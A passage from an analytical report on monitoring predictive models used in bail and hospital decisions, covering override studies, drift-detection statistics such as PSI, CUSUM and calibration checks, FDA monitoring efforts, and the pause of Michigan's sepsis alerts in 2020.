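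Gao and colleagues point out that when people always choose the same action for a type of case, past data contain nothing about the alternative. The consistency may reflect expertise, but no one can confirm that from the records.

The bleeding study avoided part of this problem. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, but usually a different specialist decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. The researchers could also see whether patients who had been sent home came back within 30 days. They acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, and a hospital stay may well prevent some deaths. A prediction can even affect how long an operation takes, since a surgeon who is running late may hurry the next operation.

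### Recovering the missing outcomes

If doctors agree that the benefits and harms of treatment are about equal for patients near the treatment threshold, say those with a predicted risk of 18% to 22%, a hospital could treat a random half of them, with ethical approval and the patients' consent, to learn how often such patients fall ill without treatment. The results would not show what would happen to untreated patients with a predicted risk of 60%. This is a proposal for checking overrides, not an established practice. A hospital could also compare patients just above and just below an existing cut-off without randomizing, but the comparison would be unreliable if reviewers had adjusted scores to move patients across the cut-off.

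Courts can randomly decide whether a judge sees a model's advice, even though they can't jail people at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a promise to return.

Their method can compare error rates with and without advice even when neither rate is known. For example, suppose there are two random groups of 1,000 defendants. Without advice, a judge releases 600 people who behave well and 100 who don't. With advice, the judge releases 630 who behave well and 110 who don't. Because the groups are random, about the same number in each would have behaved well if released. Advice therefore spared 30 more people an unnecessary bail demand and led to 10 more mistaken releases. That is a net reduction of 20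 mistakes, which can be calculated without knowing how many people faced unnecessary bail in total.

In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 25% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

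Advice can also affect decisions without changing what a judge believes about the risk. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges can expect less blame for a mistake the algorithm also made. A trial of this kind therefore measures the overall effect of giving judges recommendations, including any protection from blame, and not just the value of the information.

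Angelova and colleagues instead compared judges in a city where cases reached them almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending that trend suggests that 14% would misbehave if all of these defendants were released, as the algorithm would do. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at a cut-off that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look less accurate merely for being stricter.

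Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. Without the near-random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) cautions that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people.

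These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. However, the two studies differed in both their tools and their method of comparison. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Some of the algorithm's extra errors may have come from its stricter threshold, and Angelova and colleagues' method would have removed that difference in strictness.

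Few hospitals could copy the comparison between judges without changing how they assign patients. Senior doctors often get the hardest cases, and patients who arrive at night may differ from those who arrive during the day.

An independent panel of experts could judge cases whose outcomes are hidden or altered. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the nearest example among these studies, assessed 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions and classed 158 of the overrides as inappropriate because they put patients at risk. This kind of assessment doesn't require waiting for a patient to be harmed. But a panel measures agreement with expert opinion, which may be out of date after a concept shift. The panel also sees only what is in the file, so if the reviewer acted on something the patient said and didn't write it down, the panel could mark a good override as a mistake.

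### Slow feedback, rare events and disputed goals

When outcomes take two years to observe, as in Allegheny, a service can still store the model's outputs and the reviewers' reasons from the first day. The delay would make a correction for reviewers' bias much less reliable, because the reviewers and the families may both have changed by the time the service can calculate it. A panel could give earlier feedback, if the service treats the panel's verdicts as provisional.

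Rare events make it hard to compare individual reviewers. If 25 reviewers share 500 overrides equally, each has 20. A reviewer who was right 12 times has a success rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The service would learn more by combining all the reviewers' overrides and comparing the reasons given for them. Even the combined overrides may include too few of the worst outcomes for this comparison. If 1% of released defendants commit a violent crime, about five of 500 defendants released through lenient overrides would do so.

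People may also disagree about what counts as a right answer. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or misconduct weighted by its social cost. But the law in the city they studied required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may have several aims, so one who departs from a risk score isn't necessarily mistaken about the risk. In medicine too, Sivaraman and colleagues argue, the outcome a model predicts is often only part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. An agency should define a right answer before it evaluates anyone. Otherwise it could judge people on a quantity they weren't predicting, as Fildes and Goodwin at first did with the retailer's planners.

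In the table below, "tested" means that researchers have applied the practice, or checked the idea behind it, using real decisions in medicine or public safety. None of these studies measured whether introducing a practice improved reviewers' overrides.

| Practice | Hidden or altered outcomes | Slow feedback | Rare events | Disputed goals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original output | Works | Works | Works | Works | Tested |
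| Record the reason | Works | Works | Works | Works | Tested, often with poor records |
| Override on outside information | Usable, but hard to check | Usable, but checked late | Usable, if reviewers are pooled | Needs agreement on what is relevant | Tested, with mixed results |
| Avoid changes that alter no action | Works | Works | Works | Works | Proposed |
| Score overrides against the model | Needs a remedy | Possible, but late | Needs pooled data | Needs an agreed outcome | Tested in bail |
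| Correct habitual bias | Needs a remedy | Unreliable | Unreliable | Needs an agreed outcome | Proposed |
| Compare with the best automated rival | Needs a remedy | Possible, but late | Needs pooled data | Needs agreed losses | Tested in bail and emergency care |

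## Detecting that the input data have changed

Outcomes can take years to become known, and some never are, so a model may make hundreds of errors before a service can measure its accuracy directly. The service therefore needs earlier signs that its data have changed. The earliest signs are easy to collect and cover every case, but they measure changes in the data, not the model's accuracy.

### Planned changes and data-quality checks

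Hospitals plan most changes to software, equipment and coding in advance, so staff can be warned before any new data arrive. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that routine IT procedures flag every institution-wide change that could affect a model's inputs. They cite a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time diagnosis codes switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, although the illnesses themselves could not have changed that quickly.

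Before the model uses a record, software can check that the required fields are filled in, the values are physically possible, and the data feed is up to date. But checks on single records aren't enough. The false zeros in the Allegheny tool could have passed them, because zero is a valid entry for a family with no previous referrals. A daily count of zeros might have exposed the fault if enough families were affected.

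Ordinary IT monitoring doesn't detect changes in the input data. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model can deteriorate while processor and memory use look normal.

Data can also change in meaning while remaining valid. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when staff ordered the test mattered more in a predictive model than the result. Doctors tend to order some tests when they are worried. If a hospital starts ordering such a test for everyone, each record will still pass every check, but the order will no longer indicate that a doctor was worried.

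### Comparing new inputs with old ones

In that example, many more patients would suddenly have the test, and a comparison with earlier months would show it. A common measure for such comparisons is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input such as age into bands and compares each band's share of cases with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

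The sum runs over all the bands, and the index is zero if no share has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

If patients aged 65 or over go from a quarter of the total to three quarters, the PSI is 0.5 × ln 3 for the older band plus −0.5 × ln(1/3) for the younger one, or 1.10. As the table shows, we can learn little about errors from this number.

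| Hypothetical change | PSI for age | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More older patients, model wrong for 6% of both groups | 1.10 | 6% | 6% |
| More older patients, model wrong for 4% of younger and 12% of older ones | 1.10 | 6% | 10% |
| Same ages, but the relation between inputs and illness changes | 0 | 6% | 10% |

A two-sample test addresses a different question, which is whether chance alone could easily explain the difference between two sets of data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a numerical input:

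D = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. With n cases in each period, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n).

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the cumulative distributions of an input, such as age, in two periods and reports a shift if the largest gap between them exceeds a limit. At the 5% level, the limit is 0.019 with 10,000 patients in each period. If half of last month's patients were under 60 and 52% of this month's are, the test will report a shift that is real but probably trivial. With 200 patients in each period, the limit is 0.136, so the test could miss a substantial change. A service that tests 50 inputs every month at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a month when nothing has changed. A stricter level would reduce false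 alarms but make real changes harder to detect.

A service that treats seasonal illnesses should use the previous January as the baseline for this January, because a comparison with July will raise an alarm every winter. Tests on one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. An analyst can look for this by training a second model to tell old records from new ones. If it does no better than chance on records it hasn't seen, there is little sign that the inputs have changed.

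*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) defines a pure concept shift as one that leaves p(x) unchanged. None of these methods can detect such a shift, however many cases they cover, because they use only x.

According to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, recorded diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new codes and payment categories. Recorded mortality among these patients fell. Their temperatures and blood pressures could have looked much the same before and after, even though the label a model was meant to predict now covered many more people.

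### Changes in the scores

A service can compare scores in the same way as inputs. A change in an input that the model barely uses will hardly affect the scores, so this comparison avoids some alarms about harmless changes. But an unchanged model calculates its scores from the inputs alone, so if the inputs stay the same, the scores do too, and the comparison also misses a pure concept shift.

In the earlier example of a prevalence shift, illness fell from 10% of patients to 2%, and alarms fell from 17% of outputs to 11.4%. The PSI for the change in alarms is only 0.026, which the rule of thumb treats as negligible. But a two-sample test of the same proportions gives a difference of about 11 standard errors, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A manager using only the PSI would miss the change, while one using the test would know that alarms had become rarer but not that six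 out of seven were now false.

### Reports from reviewers and the override rate

Reviewers can notice things that the data don't record. Finlayson and colleagues describe a commercial melanoma classifier whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. A nurse would know that a clinic had started using pens long before anyone calculated an error rate. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to give front-line staff a way to report a suspected shift, which a governance committee would then investigate.

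A lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, since few of the heart-sound participants mentioned the system's decline without prompting. Feedback buttons can also be unreliable. deepc's *How to monitor AI in radiology*, a vendor's blog post, describes a dataset in which radiologists and the AI system were known to agree on every case, yet the radiologists' button presses indicated agreement in only 70%. The post is not independent research, but it illustrates how a button can measure something its designers did not intend.

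The override rate needs no extra work from reviewers, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes physicians' overrides among the signals to monitor. In terms of the error rate p, the catch rate d and the wrongful override rate f:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Very different combinations can give the same result. In the invented service, suppose errors triple while the catch rate falls from 60% to 22%.

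| Each month, out of 10,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 1,200 |
| Errors corrected | 240 | 264 |
| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones | 288 | 264 |
| All overrides | 528 | 528 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 160 | 936 |

The override rate is 5.28% in both months, although reviewers accept almost six times as many errors in the second. The share of overrides that are right even rises, from 45% to 50%. A manager might take the steady override rate as proof that the model is still performing well. The service can't tell whether a steady rate means that nothing has changed or that reviewers are accepting more errors unless it checks some of the outputs they accepted.

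A change in the override rate can also be hard to interpret. The rate could rise because the model has got worse, new staff distrust it, or a form has made overriding easier. Comparing reviewers who see similar cases would help, since a worse model should affect all the reviewers' rates, while a change in one team's habits should affect only that team's.

### A monthly audit of 200 cases

An audit sample can settle the question because the auditor checks accepted outputs as well as changed ones. Suppose the invented service checks 200 random outputs a month. At the normal error rate of 4%, it expects 8 errors. The actual number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n·p·(1 − p)), or 2.77. A common choice is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above what is expected:

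limit = n·p + 3 × √(n·p·(1 − p)) = 8 + 3 × 2.77 = 16.3

The alarm therefore goes off at 17 errors. If the error rate stays at 4%, this happens by chance in about 0.3% of months, or about once every 28 years.

If the error rate rises to 12%, the sample should contain about 24 errors, and the audit has a 95% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. A rise to 8% is much harder to detect, because the expected number of errors is 16, just short of the limit, and the chance of an alarm is 43%. The service would still benefit from detecting it, since reviewing every output becomes worthwhile at 6.3%.

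If a service reviews only selected outputs, the sample also has to include outputs that were not selected. In the earlier example of selective review, a random sample of 200 unflagged outputs would have contained four or five errors before the shift and about 21 after it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, patient group or generation of devices. If the error rate rose from 4% to 20% at a clinic with a tenth of the invented service's patients, the overall rate would be only 5.6%, and the monthly audit would have about a 6% chance of raising an alarm. The service could sample extra cases from small or newly equipped clinics, as long as it analysed them separately or weighted them when estimating the overall rate.

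The audit is also slow to detect a change in reviewers' performance, because eight errors a month are too few to measure a catch rate. A year of audits would contain about 96 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. A test with planted errors would detect a change sooner.

### Adding up small excesses

With a monthly limit, the service forgets each result as soon as the next one arrives. Four months with 13, 12, 14 and 12 errors would never trigger an alarm, even though every count is well above 8. A cumulative-sum chart, usually known as a CUSUM chart, carries the excess forward:

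S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in month t, and k is an allowance that the service subtracts each month. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of good months can't hide a later rise in errors. The service raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h.

A sensible k is about halfway between the count expected now and the count that would cause concern. If 8 errors are expected and 14 (an error rate of 7%) would cause concern, k is 11. In the four months above, S is 2, 3, 6 and then 7. If h is 7, the alarm comes in the fourth month.

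These values of k and h give about as many false alarms as the monthly limit of 17, so the two methods can be compared fairly.

| True error rate | Chance that the monthly limit triggers in the first month | Average wait with the monthly limit | Average wait with the CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.3% | 28 years | 28 years |
| 6% | 9% | 10.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 8% | 43% | 2.3 months | 2.0 months |
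| 12% | 95% | 1.0 months | 1.1 months |

The chart almost halves the wait when the error rate rises to 6%, but makes little difference at 8% and is slightly slower at 12%. Since a service doesn't know in advance how large a shift will be, it could use both methods, though this would cause somewhat more false alarms. The chart also roughly dates the start of the decline to just after the last month when S was zero, which can help staff connect the decline with a new scanner or a software update.

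The waits in the table assume that the error rate jumps to its new level and stays there. If it rises by a fraction of a point each month, both methods will take longer to detect the change. If the service keeps recalculating its "normal" rate from recent months, a slow increase may never trigger an alarm, because the baseline will rise too. The reference rate should come from a fixed period when the model was known to work.

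### Comparing predicted risks with outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a service can check calibration. If each patient i has a predicted risk r_i, the expected number of events is the sum of those risks. The difference from the observed number, O, can be expressed in standard deviations:

z = (O − Σ r_i) / √(Σ r_i(1 − r_i))

A z above about 3 or below about −3 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the invented service after the fall in prevalence, 1,140 patients have an alarm with a displayed risk of 47%. About 536 of them should be ill, but only 160 are, which gives a z of −22. The service could detect this without a whole month of data, because the first 50 alarms would include about 7 ill patients instead of the expected 24, which already gives a z of −4.7. A hospital that learns within days whether a patient had sepsis could notice the change in the first week.

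The total can conceal errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and another 100 a predicted risk of 30%, and 20 in each group fall ill. The expected and observed totals are both 40. Checking the groups separately gives a z of +3.3 for the first and −2.2 for the second. An analyst can summarise this pattern by fitting a line to the log-odds:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

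For a perfectly calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. In this example b is 0, because patients with higher scores are no more likely to be ill.

Monitoring only the model's discrimination would miss some of these problems. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. A change in prevalence alone leaves the AUC the same, even when the displayed risks are three times too high.

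Treatment complicates the calibration check, because when it prevents an illness, the predicted risk looks too high. Finlayson and colleagues cite research on a heart-disease model in England that became miscalibrated over time, mostly because of a trend that the researchers attributed to the growing use of statins. When a calibration alarm goes off, someone still has to work out why predictions and outcomes have diverged.

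The other limitation is delay. When the full outcome takes two years to observe, as in Allegheny, a shorter-term outcome, such as a new report within three months, would allow an earlier check, as long as it still predicts the outcome that matters.

### How hospitals monitor deployed models

Many hospitals do little to detect changes in their input data. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that in 2022 about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample from 2024 in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after introducing it, but most of those had no continuous method for detecting drift. The surveys covered different things, so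 they can't show whether practice improved between the two years.

The same review describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model that researchers followed for 19 weeks after deployment. Its AUC averaged about 0.70 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when measured separately for each quarter of that period. A hospital that checked only once could have overestimated or underestimated the model's average performance.

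British evidence points to a similar weakness. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in the National Health Service. When the systems went live, monitoring plans and rules for stopping were among the less complete items, while data governance and procurement were more complete. Two deployments are too few to generalise from, and the researchers didn't formally test whether different assessors would score them alike. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* now advises hospitals to name a person responsible for monitoring and to include monitoring in their existing safety procedures.

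*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) says that a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't trace the claim to a primary paper or check what counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the count is right, some hospitals may have had oversight that the studies didn't report. Readers shouldn't rely on the figure until someone identifies the review.

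Evans (2026) reviewed 32 published frameworks for developing and reporting on clinical decision support and found that none suggested involving clinicians in surveillance after a product reached the market. This is a gap in the advice available to hospitals, though hospitals may still involve clinicians in practice.

There is also little research on how well monitoring works. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources on monitoring methods. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. A July 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, still found limited direct evidence from live systems. Outside medicine, Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to monitor and govern machine-learning systems, and found that more proposed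 a design or prototype than tested one in realistic use.

*Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which concludes that there are no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use, and that reliable correct answers to check predictions against are often unavailable at scale. The statistics behind a CUSUM chart are well understood, but there has been little testing of whether a hospital using one would discover a failing model early enough to protect patients.

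Small hospitals face the added difficulty of having few cases to audit. A hospital that can audit only 50 cases a month would expect two errors at a 4% error rate, and a three-standard-deviation limit would trigger an alarm at seven. If the error rate tripled, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be only 39%. Pooling results across hospitals could help when the same model fails everywhere, but not when the cause is local. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, planned to collect such results from several large health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*.

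### The FDA's work on performance monitoring

The FDA has asked for advice on monitoring but has not yet set requirements based on the answers. In September 2025, it published a request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. The agency wanted practical methods for managing performance drift, including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). It also asked about the use of human expert review (Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The request did not create new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

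In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which describes several possible approaches to monitoring devices on the market in proportion to their risk (FDA, 2026). Such devices may add a new source of change. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that a manufacturer may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as its own. If another company supplies and updates that model, the device's outputs could change while the patients and their data stay the same. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases would reveal such a change, which comparing inputs would miss.

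The discussion paper is not draft guidance or policy. It drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it reaches the market, in return for more monitoring afterwards. Patients could get useful devices sooner, but monitoring would become much more important because they would depend on hospitals and manufacturers to detect failures that a premarket study might have caught. Many hospitals don't yet monitor the models they already have.

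## Changing the amount of review after a shift

When an audit suggests that a model has got worse, a service can have people check more of its outputs. This may be the right response, but it takes staff time and does not fix the cause of the errors. The service also has several other options.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a data fault | Inputs are missing or wrongly recorded | Past decisions may still rest on the fault |
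| Move the threshold | Staff get too many or too few alarms | Fewer false alarms mean more missed cases, and vice versa |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong | Doesn't improve the ranking |
| Review more cases | Errors have increased and reviewers can still recognise them | Takes time and adds wrongful overrides |
| Limit the model to cases it still handles | Errors are concentrated in a group that staff can identify | People must decide the other cases |
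| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for good | Needs new outcomes, which take time to collect |
| Return to the fallback procedure | People do better without the model than with it | Takes the most staff time |

### Repairing or restricting the model

It makes sense to look for a data fault first, because fixing one can restore the model without changing anyone's work. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that, after a major IT update, a team from several disciplines look for the root cause. The team may find that the meaning of a field has changed, that the model needs retraining, or both. The service should also rerun the cases it processed during the fault and re-examine those where the output changes.

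Moving the threshold is quick and easy to undo. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that when researchers criticised the sepsis model's performance at the University of Michigan, Epic replied that they had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives.

Hospitals can also mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues' study of the updated sepsis model found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Muting may also make the alerts less useful. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated it at one regional health system, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms muted later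 alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

Recalibration needs fewer new outcomes than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. When a disease becomes more or less common, Finlayson and colleagues would recalibrate first and retrain only if necessary.

Limiting where a model is used can preserve its benefits in the places where it still works. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for rheumatoid arthritis whose AUC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The first hospital could reasonably have used the model while the second did without it.

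The evidence for retraining is mixed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate updates to a model that predicts death within two weeks. Updating the model when a statistical test detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, better than leaving it unchanged. The best version was trained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes. Training for too long made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

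Sixty days is a long wait at the start of an outbreak, and recent data don't always help. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that models predicting death after surgery deteriorated during the pandemic, and that training them only on the latest data did not make them more robust. The change may also be temporary, so developers who rebuild a model for a crisis may finish just as the crisis ends. *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* describes a model of a bacterial disease that performed worst in 2021 but returned to its pre-pandemic performance in 2022.

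### Michigan's sepsis alert in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its sepsis model between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. It was using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, with an alert threshold of 6 for inpatients. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable".

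In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Singh co-wrote, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame a shift in the data. They write that the pandemic changed the hospital's patients and fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In this report's terms, the first change is a covariate shift and the second is a concept shift. They call the alerts "spurious" but give no figures for their accuracy.

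Wong, Singh and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
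| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study doesn't report staffing, but each nurse would have had 43% more alerts to deal with if the number of nurses on duty stayed the same, and more than twice as many if it fell in line with the number of patients. The share of patients who had alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, but results were mixed at smaller ones.

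Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. The cancellations explain part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%, and the number would have stayed at 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were more likely to trigger one, presumably because many were seriously ill with COVID-19.

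### More alerts or worse alerts

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts became less accurate. Suppose a ward used to get 100 alerts a week, of which 12 were right, and now gets 143. If 17 of those are right, accuracy is about the same, and staff find five more patients with sepsis by reviewing the extra alerts. In that case the ward needs more staff. If only 12 are right, staff review 43 more alerts without finding any more patients, and the ward needs a better model or none. The hospital could distinguish these cases by checking a random sample of alerts, but not by counting them.

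Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy fell. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, and the pandemic probably made many hospitals more like those centres. But *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes a model of hospital-acquired infection, trained on 2018 and 2019 data, that kept an AUC of about 0.71 on data from 2020 to 2025.

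The sepsis model was already inaccurate before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 38,455 pre-pandemic hospital stays at Michigan. A summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of hospital stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert therefore involved sepsis.

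Staff may also have suspected many of those cases already. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a finding that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 53% when limited to data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

An alert doesn't help a patient if nobody has time to answer it, so the hospital probably lost little by pausing the alerts. The decision seems sensible whether or not accuracy had fallen. But neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study reports what happened to patients during the pause, so they can't show that switching off the alerts was better than, say, raising the threshold.

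### Comparing the model with unaided decisions

Whether to stop using a model depends on how well people would decide without it. Suppose staff in the invented hospital service make the wrong decision in 10% of cases when they work unaided, and each decision takes 3 units of their time, compared with 1 unit for a review. As before, each mistake counts as 100 units and reviewers wrongly change 3% of correct outputs. For 10,000 unaided decisions, the mistakes come to 100,000 units and the staff time to 30,000, for a total of 130,000.

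| Monthly cost when the model is wrong in | 4% of cases | 12% of cases | 25% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40,000 | 120,000 | 250,000 |
| Full review, 60% of errors caught | 54,800 | 84,400 | 132,500 |
| Full review, 30% of errors caught | 66,800 | 120,400 | 207,500 |
| Unaided decisions | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |

At an error rate of 12%, full review with a 60% catch rate is clearly the best of these options. At 25%, unaided decisions become slightly better. They take three times as much staff time, but leave 1,000 patients with a wrong result instead of 1,225.

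With u as the unaided error rate and k as the cost of an unaided decision, the fallback is cheaper than full review when

u·M + k < p·(1 − d)·M + (1 − p)·f·W + c

Together with the earlier break-even formula, this gives the range of error rates in which full review is the cheapest of the three arrangements.

| Catch rate | Accept outputs without review | Review every output | Decide unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
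| 60% | Below 6.3% | 6.3% to 24.3% | Above 24.3% |
| 30% | Below 12.1% | 12.1% to 13.4% | Above 13.4% |

If the catch rate halves, full review is the best choice only in a range about one percentage point wide, so a service should measure the catch rate again before ordering full review.

Using the model for only some patients can give a lower total than full review or a complete return to the fallback. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 patients have a new disease, and the model is wrong about 2,000 of them and 500 of the other 6,000, an overall error rate of 25%. If staff decide the 4,000 cases unaided, review the model's outputs for the rest, and catch 60% of its errors there, the total is 94,500 units. This works only if staff can tell which patients have the new disease, for example from a reliable test.

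### When more review fails

The new cases may be missing from the reviewers' experience as well as from the model's training data. Before 2020, fever often meant a bacterial infection, both in the patients the nurses had treated and in the data used to train the sepsis model. If that relationship changed, a nurse who relied on fever could have made the same mistakes as the model and seen no reason to override it. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may not have led to the right care, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

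Unfamiliar cases also make unaided decisions worse. If staff without the model were wrong 15% of the time instead of 10%, the fallback would cost 180,000 units. That is more than full review at a model error rate of 25% (132,500), but less than the same review if reviewers caught only 30% of errors (207,500). An unaided error rate measured in normal times can therefore be misleading in a crisis. The service needs a new estimate from the new cases, even from a small sample.

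A pandemic or disaster also leaves reviewers less time just as errors increase. If staff had only 500 of the 1,000 hours a month needed for full review, they could review half of the outputs. With a model error rate of 25% and a 60% catch rate, reviewing a random half would raise the monthly cost from 132,500 units to 191,250. A good rule for selecting outputs would reduce this cost, though the shift may have made the rule unreliable too.

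If an unaided decision costs more because it takes longer, it takes 18 minutes instead of six, and the fallback needs 3,000 hours a month. With only 1,000 hours, staff could decide 3,333 cases, and the service would have to act on the other 6,667 outputs unchecked. This combination would cost 210,000 units. Full review would cost much less, unless the service could find more staff.

Reviewers can also stop responding. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites one major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue and workload. Sending such staff more cases would probably achieve little.

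### Triggers, authority and fallback staffing

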